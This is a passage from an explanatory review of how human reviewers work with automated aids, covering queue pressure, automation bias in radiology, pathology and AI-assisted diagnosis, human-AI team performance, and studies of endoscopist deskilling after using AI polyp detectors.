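A more important problem is that K stays fixed while θ rises. In the example, an escaped error takes the same team an average of 1.5 hours to correct. A minute spent starting to check a draft with risk π saves 2 × 1.5 × π, or 3π, minutes of later correction, so checking saves the team time overall whenever the risk is above one in three. The threshold of 0.329 is just below that point. If congestion pushed the threshold above one in three, reviewers who followed the rule would lengthen their own queue. Giving an hour of correction the same value as an hour of checking would, in this example, keep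 the threshold below one in three however bad the congestion became.

People can also exploit a fixed threshold. A fraudster who learns which claims nobody reads, for example, will try to make theirs look similar. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some of the checks random for this reason.

Some indirect evidence suggests that reviewers check less under pressure. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that got a substantive human review fell as the number of changes per reviewer rose. The checking rule predicts this decline, but the records would look much the same if reviewers had become less careful out of habit.

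### Following advice when the queue is long

A reviewer can also save time by accepting the aid's answer. In a laboratory experiment described in *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) tested whether people do this more when customers arrive faster. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports that roughly 400 people took part.

In an experiment by Snyder and colleagues, participants saw how a simulated customer had rated four jokes and then chose one of eight others to recommend. Participants with an algorithm could click a button to see and select its recommendation, and could still change their selection before submitting it. The experiment had five rounds of five minutes each. Under high load, a customer arrived every eight seconds on average, and the screen showed the line of customers waiting. Participants' pay depended on how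 much the customer liked the joke and how long the customer had been in the system, including the wait.

Participants followed the algorithm's advice more often when their workload was high and when the algorithm was better. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one made better recommendations, and those with the worse one did slightly worse. So relying more on advice under pressure can raise or lower quality, depending on how good the advice is.

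The effect on speed was much more limited. Participants served customers faster than those without an algorithm only when the load was high and they had the better algorithm. In the other conditions, participants with an algorithm would have earned more by speeding up, but many seem to have considered its advice in addition to the joke ratings. Participants with the better algorithm and a high load were faster even when the comparison includes only customers for whom they used the advice, and they became especially fast in the later rounds as they came to accept it by default.

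This pattern only partly fits Bartolucci and Vivo's rule, in which a reviewer spends less time on each draft whenever time becomes more valuable. Snyder and colleagues' participants used advice more when they were busy, but a high load alone wasn't enough for the algorithm to save them time. An aid may not shorten a company's queue on quiet days, since staff could spend the time they save deliberating about the advice.

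People may also need time to find out how good an aid is. Under high load, about 37 customers arrived per round, which gave participants many chances to learn. An earlier working paper, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022), found that teaching people about the algorithm could increase their reliance on it, especially through abstract descriptions of its benefits. That is useful if the algorithm is good, but it could just as easily persuade people to follow a bad one.

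Recommending jokes is very different from reading scans. A poor joke costs a few cents, and participants could not be certain of the right answer however careful they were. People whose mistakes could hurt someone may well be slower to accept advice under pressure, though they may also have more experience with a particular aid than participants could get in 25 minutes.

### What reviewers can see and the order they work in

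If people speed up when they see work piling up, a manager might want to display the queue on a large screen. Kagan tested this in a series of online experiments without an automated aid. Participants filled grocery orders by picking products from a picture catalogue. Orders had one, three or ten items and arrived on a fixed schedule, and participants had to complete every order before they could leave. In some rounds any mistake meant redoing the order, which gave a clean measure of speed. Other rounds allowed one mistake in the larger orders, which gave a measure of care.

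In the first experiment, 100 participants worked faster just after a new order had arrived. They took 4.7 seconds less per order in the first ten seconds after an arrival than when more than a minute had passed, or about 20% less time after adjusting for order size. They did not make more mistakes. If an overloaded review team with a utilisation of 1.10 could cut its time per review by 20% and sustain that, its utilisation would fall to 0.88 and its queue would become stable.

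Workers don't seem to sustain the faster pace that follows each new arrival. In a later experiment, Kagan showed one group the full queue and another only the current order, and both groups worked in order of arrival. Orders took 19.2 seconds on average with the queue visible and 20.8 with it hidden, and the error rates were 11.1% and 10.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Kagan concludes that slower work in quiet moments offsets the bursts after each arrival.

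With about 100 people in each group, though, the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect. The adjusted difference in time was 1.3 seconds, but within the margin of error, hiding the queue could have made people anywhere from slightly faster to about a fifth slower. This result gives little reason to count on a visible queue to speed up an individual's work. Teams may be different, because people who share a queue can see whether their colleagues are doing their part.

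When participants could choose which order to do next, they were more likely to take a small one first if another order had just arrived. Careless people tended to take the easy orders first, which mostly explains why medium-sized orders taken ahead of an older, larger one had an error rate of 17.2%, compared with 9.0% for those done in turn. When Kagan compared each person's work only with their own other work, the link between jumping the queue and making mistakes largely disappeared.

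Kagan then assigned the order of work at random.

| Order of work | Seconds per order | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's choice | 18.6 | 11.4% |
| Order of arrival | 19.2 | 11.1% |
| Easiest first | 18.9 | 7.9% |

Requiring people to do the easiest orders first cut mistakes by about 30% without slowing them down. Most of the improvement was among the weaker performers, who may have benefited from building up to the large orders. Working in order of arrival made no difference on average, but it slowed the most capable people, who had apparently been good at organising their own work.

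In this experiment anyone could see the size of an order at a glance. Kagan cites a field study of radiologists in which those who departed from the assigned sequence were slower, partly because looking through the queue for the next case takes time. An aid that estimates each case's difficulty could save that time. But starting with the easiest cases makes the hardest ones wait longest, and in medical or fraud work those may be the most urgent. Delegation can also leave the reviewer with few easy cases to start on, if the aid closes the simple ones.

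## Accepting wrong advice and missing unflagged errors

Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, such as by rejecting a sound insurance claim because the aid flagged it as fraudulent. A reviewer makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the aid did not flag. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an omission error on a busy screening day, when the aid marks nothing on a mammogram and the radiologist signs it off as normal without a close look, missing a small tumour.

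Following wrong advice isn't always over-reliance. Suppose an aid is right on 95% of cases, a reviewer working alone is right on 85%, and the reviewer can't tell which of the aid's answers are wrong. The reviewer does best by always following the aid, which means accepting wrong advice on 5% of cases. Following wrong advice is over-reliance when the reviewer had good reason to doubt the answer or an easy way to check it. Researchers often count "negative consultations", in which wrong advice overturns a person's correct judgement, but this count also includes some reliance that was sensible at the time.

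Reliance can also improve how people look at a case. The Radiological Society of North America reported on a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with an aid, and eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at regions with real lesions. The study found no evidence that their total reading time changed.

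### Why people stop checking

The classic experiment on omission errors, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), had 40 people steer by hand and manage fuel in a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Meanwhile, an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and the participants were supposed to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for the others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

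After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. They could clearly see the failures, so they seem to have missed them because the steering and fuel tasks took their attention. This differs from the vigilance decrement, in which attention fades even though the person has nothing else to do.

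Building on such results in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on how people divide their attention. They found both in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The role of attention would explain why expertise gives limited protection. Expertise helps people interpret evidence they look at, but an expert with several things to do also learns that the aid seldom fails, and looks elsewhere. If that is right, experience should protect people better against a wrong recommendation, which at least draws their attention to something, than against a missing flag.

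### Experiments with wrong recommendations

The best-known test of wrong advice in medicine is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by level of experience.

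| Experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the study had no unaided readings, so these figures compare wrong advice with correct advice and don't isolate the harm done by wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of cases correctly on their own, correct advice raised their score by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40. The aid was also wrong on 30% of the later cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in a clinic.

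In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an aid that sometimes flagged an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the wrongly flagged scans as unremarkable without the aid, but only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. With 30 readings per group, each group probably had only three people, so this doesn't show that very experienced readers are immune to wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study in Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice on mammograms in about a third of cases.

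Pathologists seem to have been harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from an automated aid. They abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. Some of those reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, which the study couldn't separate out because nobody repeated the task unaided. Overall, the experts were more accurate with the aid.

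A numerical task like this also allows a finer measure, the weight that a person gives to advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the aid gives 60% and the final answer is 50%, the aid's estimate has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that experts gave the aid's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Equal weighting is reasonable if the two estimates are independent and equally good. Under time pressure, the experts relied on the aid more. They did not accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their answers were further from the truth. Experts with more professional experience relied on the aid less.

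*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors who had learned about the weaknesses of AI still followed its errors. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

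The physicians given unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted share of cases with the right leading diagnosis was 18.3 points lower in the group with planted errors. Only half of that group's cases had planted errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points, assuming that the errors didn't affect the other three. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it wasn't enough.

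People may be more careful outside the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The four that found none all used domain experts on tasks that matched their work, and the studies that found bias under those conditions reported much weaker effects. Many of the rest used paid online participants, who have no stake in the answer and earn more by finishing quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI.

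Wrong advice from people can also reduce accuracy. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount.

### When the aid flags nothing

Researchers have studied omission errors less in medicine, but one small experiment measured them directly. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without an aid, then the same cases with one six weeks later.

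The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the aid missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean there was nothing to find. Their long experience didn't prevent this, which fits the attention account, though ten readers are too few to compare levels of experience. The researchers deliberately filled the test set with the aid's mistakes, so the figures don't show how many cancers a screening service would miss.

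### What an independent check is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the reviewer really checks. Suppose an aid catches 90% of faulty cases, and the reviewer catches 80% of whatever faulty cases they check, including those the aid missed. The team deals correctly with everything the aid flags. If the reviewer checks a share s of the unflagged cases, the share of errors that escape is

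0.10 × (1 − 0.8s)

| Unflagged cases checked | Errors that escape |
|---|---|
| All | 2% |
| Half | 6% |
| None | 10% |

The escape rate is the same whether the reviewer skips cases because they trust the aid too much or because they are short of time. The aid is still useful in every row, since fewer errors escape than the 20% the reviewer would miss working alone. But an organisation may expect only 2% of errors to escape, because a person is officially checking everything, when the actual rate is 6% or more.

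Checking every unflagged case takes a lot of work, which helps explain why people skip it. If 50 of 1,000 cases are faulty and the aid flags 45 of them with no false alarms, five errors remain among the other 955 cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would read all 955 to find four, or about 240 cases per error found. Even 80% is probably optimistic, given how often people miss rare targets.

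The 2% figure also assumes that the reviewer is as good at finding the aid's misses as at finding other errors. In practice, an error that is hard for the aid may be hard for the person too. If φ is the correlation between the aid's misses and the reviewer's, and the reviewer checks everything and still catches 80% of errors overall, the escape rate becomes

0.02 + 0.12φ

If the correlation between the reviewer's misses and the aid's is one third, 6% of errors escape. A reviewer who reads every case then adds no more protection than one whose misses are independent of the aid's but who skips half the cases. At a correlation of two thirds, the reviewer misses everything the aid misses, so 10% of errors escape and the check adds no protection. The number of people or systems that check a case is therefore a poor guide to its safety.

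Seeing the aid's output can make a reviewer even more likely to repeat its mistakes. If the reviewer in the example did as well on the errors the aid missed as Taib and colleagues' readers did, 2.9% of errors would escape when the reviewer looked without the aid and 6.1% when the reviewer saw its marks. A service can avoid that increase by changing when reviewers see the aid's output, but this doesn't prevent shared mistakes on cases that are hard for both.

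### When the pair beats the better of the two

In the calculation, the reviewer can only add to what the aid catches. In most experiments, the person makes the final decision and can also overrule the aid when it is right, so the pair may do worse than the aid alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with an AI aid did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23). Where only measured performance mattered, it would usually have been better to use the stronger of the two alone.

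The average combines two opposite results. The pair did better than either the person or the aid alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the aid alone when the aid was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows this pattern with the aid's accuracy and the interface held constant.

| Task | Person alone | Aid alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
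| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The difference in accuracy between the person and the aid also contributes. On hotel reviews, the aid is right 73% of the time and people are right 55% of the time, on average, so someone who overrules the aid has to choose those cases well just to break even. With the birds, overruling the aid at random would already help, but it could never take the pair above 81%, so people must also have chosen well.

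The finding has held up with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong. Still, errors seem unlikely to be common enough to reverse both results.

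In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with Fügener and colleagues' finding that pairs did better when the aid chose which images went to a person. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the aid each judged the whole case, so the person had the difficult job of choosing between two complete answers.

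If the law requires a person to decide every claim, the relevant figure is how much better people do with the aid than alone. If a service could let the aid close some claims itself, it should also know how well the aid does on those claims without a person. A particular service can't learn that from the pooled averages, because results varied enormously between experiments.

### Ignoring good advice

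People working with a good aid also do worse than the aid alone because they use it too little. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why access to GPT-4 helped the physicians so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked it poor questions.

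Radiologists in all three groups of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time even when the suggested rating was correct.

Any remedy for over-reliance needs to be tested on correct advice as well as wrong advice. Suppose a reviewer and an aid disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the aid is right on 70 of them. A reviewer who accepts 85% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice gets 74.5 cases right on average, more than the 70 from always deferring. If a warning then lowers acceptance to 70% for correct advice and 30% for wrong advice, the reviewer accepts fewer errors on average (9 instead of 15) but gets only 70 cases right.

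### Judging first, showing confidence and giving explanations

The remedy with the clearest logic is for people to decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments, lists this among several "cognitive forcing functions" that reduce over-reliance. The German safety net already works this way, and so did the image marks in MASAI, although MASAI's radiologists saw the risk score from the start.

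In the 2026 paper *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a diagnosis from a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the AI then listed where the two diagnoses agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each one. Physicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources only, and the AI alone averaged 87%.

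The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 8 against. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference. However, the AI was usually right, and deferring to a good aid mostly improves scores, so the trial can't establish which order protects people better when the aid is wrong.

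When reviewers judge a case before seeing advice, the effect of the advice can be measured. Among physicians who judged first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after they saw the AI's analysis in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12. A service that recorded both answers could keep the same count in daily work once it learned the correct outcomes.

The trial also found, unexpectedly, that the AI's answers were less independent when physicians judged first. These physicians entered their own answers into the system, which was supposed to analyse the case separately. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An aid that repeats the reviewer's answers misses the same errors, like the highly correlated pair in the calculation above. The obvious fix is to have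 the aid analyse the case and store its answer before it receives anything from the reviewer.

Judging first may also take longer. Cases took 688 seconds on average when the reviewer judged first and 631 when the AI went first, though this difference, too, could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a team at 0.95 utilisation with the AI going first would be at about 1.04 with the reviewer going first, and its backlog would grow.

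In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people how confident the aid was made no significant difference to how well pairs did. An aid's confidence may be more useful for routing cases, as in Fügener and colleagues' experiments, than when shown to reviewers. A reviewer's own confidence isn't a dependable safeguard either. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who felt surer of their answers while using the aid relied on it more.

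Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis, but the 2026 one linked them to larger gains over people working alone. That link doesn't show that explanations help people catch the aid's errors. If an aid is usually right, an explanation that only makes it more persuasive will raise average accuracy, but it will also make people more likely to follow the aid when it is wrong.

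According to the experiments summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when the answer is much easier to check than to work out from scratch. A code reviewer can quickly test a warning that a certain line divides by zero. A fluent argument for a rare diagnosis is much harder to check, because checking it takes nearly the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Explanations and confidence scores also usually accompany something the aid has flagged, so they give a reviewer little help with errors it doesn't flag.

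## What studies show about skill after working with automation

A reviewer who misses an error because the aid didn't flag it may still be able to find such errors alone. Whether that ability lasts after months or years of working with the aid is a separate question.

An experienced reviewer may lose a skill they once had, which researchers call deskilling. A newcomer who has always had the aid may never acquire the skill. The aid may also teach people, as a colleague who keeps pointing things out would, so that they get better at working alone. Suppose three reviewers find these shares of faulty cases:

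| Reviewer | Alone, a year ago | With the aid, now | Alone, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, losing skill | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Newcomer, not learning | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Newcomer, learning from the aid | 50% | 90% | 75% |

All three possibilities look equally good in daily work. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a single measurement with the aid present can't tell them apart. Measuring unaided performance can, but for newcomers it isn't quite enough. A newcomer whose unaided performance improves from 50% to 60% may have learned from the aid, or may have learned less than they would have without it, so a study of newcomers also needs a comparison group that trained without the aid.

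### What aided results leave out

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma. The AI aid analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

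Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, studied trainees at an Austrian hospital who had done fewer than 500 colonoscopies. With an AI aid, the trainees found adenomas in 42.9% of patients, compared with 39.8% for experts using the aid and 21.5% for trainees in earlier years without it. The aided trainees' figure comes from only about 50 procedures. Nobody tested these trainees without the aid afterwards, so we don't know how much they learned from it, if anything.

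A far larger American study has the same gap. The Veterans Health Administration randomly assigned the aid to 42 of its facilities and compared them with 97 others. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where endoscopists had the aid and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. This is good evidence that the aid helps while endoscopists have it. The study's first author, Jason Dominitz, still treats deskilling as an open question and compares the aid to a car's blind-spot indicator, which drivers may come to depend on.

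### A drop in unaided detection in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) directly measured endoscopists' unaided work. Four Polish centres introduced an AI aid in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the aid came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the aid arrived with 648 from its "off" days in the following three months. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give the endoscopists time to get used to the aid. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

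The endoscopists' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were comparable, they missed about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found an adenoma.

The patients' ages can't explain much of the drop. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. The share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The second group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

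The suspension of Poland's bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, is harder to dismiss. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with the aid. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that this heavier workload could have lowered detection. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so some of the increase probably replaced the suspended screening, and the endoscopists may not have been much busier.

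The change in patients may matter more than the change in workload. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of all patients. Two details weakly support this explanation. First, even with the aid on, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any aid. A group of patients with fewer adenomas would lower both the aided and the unaided rate. Second, among patients with at least one detected adenoma, the average number found was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. Endoscopists who were overlooking more adenomas would probably have found fewer in these patients too. However, the lower rate with the aid on could be due to chance, and the margin of error on the change in the average is about a third of an adenoma either way.

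The drop was also very uneven across the four centres.

| Centre | Unaided detection before | Unaided detection after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five female endoscopists account for about two thirds of the overall shortfall. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. With so few people, this difference probably reflects those particular endoscopists and where they worked, and has little to do with their sex.

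### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if the aid caused the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. By the end of the study, each had used the aid in an average of about 39 counted procedures, plus some during the familiarisation period. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

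van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call such a change "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots polyps, endoscopists may spend less effort on watching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. That is sensible as long as the tool is on. Budzyń and colleagues have a less flattering explanation, which is that people who get used to support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both experiments suggest that behaviour can change quickly, without any forgetting.

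The study has no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. Such data would have helped to separate these explanations, since shorter inspections would point to reduced effort. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a reminder or a minimum inspection time might fix a habit, while lost skill would need practice. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics.

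### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they had an AI aid, while they used it, and after it was gone. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each of these three phases. The six experienced endoscopists had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the seven inexperienced ones had each done between 100 and 1,000. The study ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and included 5,013 procedures.

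The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 mm or larger. Norway's national quality register uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the polyp.

| Endoscopists | Before the aid | With the aid | After the aid | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
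| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The aid clearly helped the inexperienced group while they had it. More than half of the gain in the group's rate remained after the aid was removed, but mostly because of who did the procedures. The three of the seven endoscopists with the lowest rates at the start each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. If every endoscopist had kept to their original rate, the group's rate in the last phase would still have been 35.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03, which accounts for differences between endoscopists, indicates almost no change.

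Pedersen and colleagues report that they observed neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. Three of the experienced endoscopists got worse between the first and last phases, and three got better.

### How far the two studies disagree

The Polish endoscopists were all experienced, so the experienced Norwegians are the closest comparison. Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to detect a 5-point rise with the aid, and their experienced group did over 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase. Even so, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The difference between the odds ratios of 0.69 and 0.93 could be due to chance (p is about 0.07). The Norwegian result makes a large lasting loss unlikely in that group but is consistent with a moderate one.

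The two studies also measured different things.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At least one adenoma of any size, confirmed in a laboratory | At least one polyp judged to be 5 mm or larger |
| Unaided work measured | On days between aided days | After the aid was gone |
| Procedures compared | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| Main change in patients | End of screening, more patients from waiting lists | More patients with symptoms in the last phase |
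| Endoscopists who never had the aid | None | None |

The size limit matters because AI mainly helps endoscopists find small polyps. About half of the polyps in Bernhofer and colleagues' aided group were under 5 mm. If endoscopists who get used to an aid become worse at spotting tiny polyps, the Norwegian measure would not show it. The Polish data fit this possibility, since the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. The loss of skill would then be real but less harmful to patients than a 6-point drop suggests.

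Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish endoscopists were still using the aid on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling may fade once the aid is gone. This would fit a change of habits better than a loss of skill. The experienced Norwegians' procedures in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after their aided ones, which left plenty of time for old habits to return. Averaging over the whole phase could also hide a short dip just after the aid was removed.

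The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also have relied on the aid very little. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it. If they mostly ignored the aid, they had little reason to change how they look for polyps, and their results are weak evidence about endoscopists who depend on it.

### Three years of alternating in Japan

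Okumura, Kudo and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) tests the timing explanation, because the Japanese endoscopists it studied also switched back and forth between aided and unaided work. One hospital installed the aid in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. The researchers analyzed 4,712 patients, half examined with the aid and half without, matched on recorded characteristics. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

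Unaided detection did not decline over the three years. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before they had the aid continued to improve in their unaided procedures, and those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. Regression to the mean should have pulled the stronger group down, which makes their improvement somewhat more convincing. However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that people may improve over three years through experience alone, which could hide a modest harm from the aid.

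The matching wasn't perfect either. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the unaided group and 16 in the aided group. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team argue that the aid is unlikely to explain the difference, because the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and would have been hard to miss. More likely, the two groups of patients differed in ways the researchers hadn't measured. The reply also raises the possibility that endoscopists carried skills learned from the aid into their unaided work.

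Alternating between aided and unaided work therefore doesn't always lead to a lasting drop in detection. None of the three studies can establish what the aid caused, because none followed a group of endoscopists who went without it during the same months. Such a group in Poland would have shown whether the end of screening lowered detection everywhere. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. The American study had suitable control facilities, and it would have been a strong test of deskilling if the other facilities had regularly turned the aid off for a day.

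Budzyń and colleagues also argue that deskilling could make trials overstate the benefit of AI. In many trials, the same endoscopists do both the aided and the unaided procedures, so the aid looks better if using it makes their unaided work worse. In Poland, the aid appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% within the second period, but both rates were below the original 28.4%. The American results are less open to this objection because the control facilities didn't receive the aid.

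### Pilots and the skills that fade first

In aviation, which has a longer history of automation, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator. As Gan and Gan summarise the results, pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Those cognitive skills include keeping track of where the aircraft is and what to do next.

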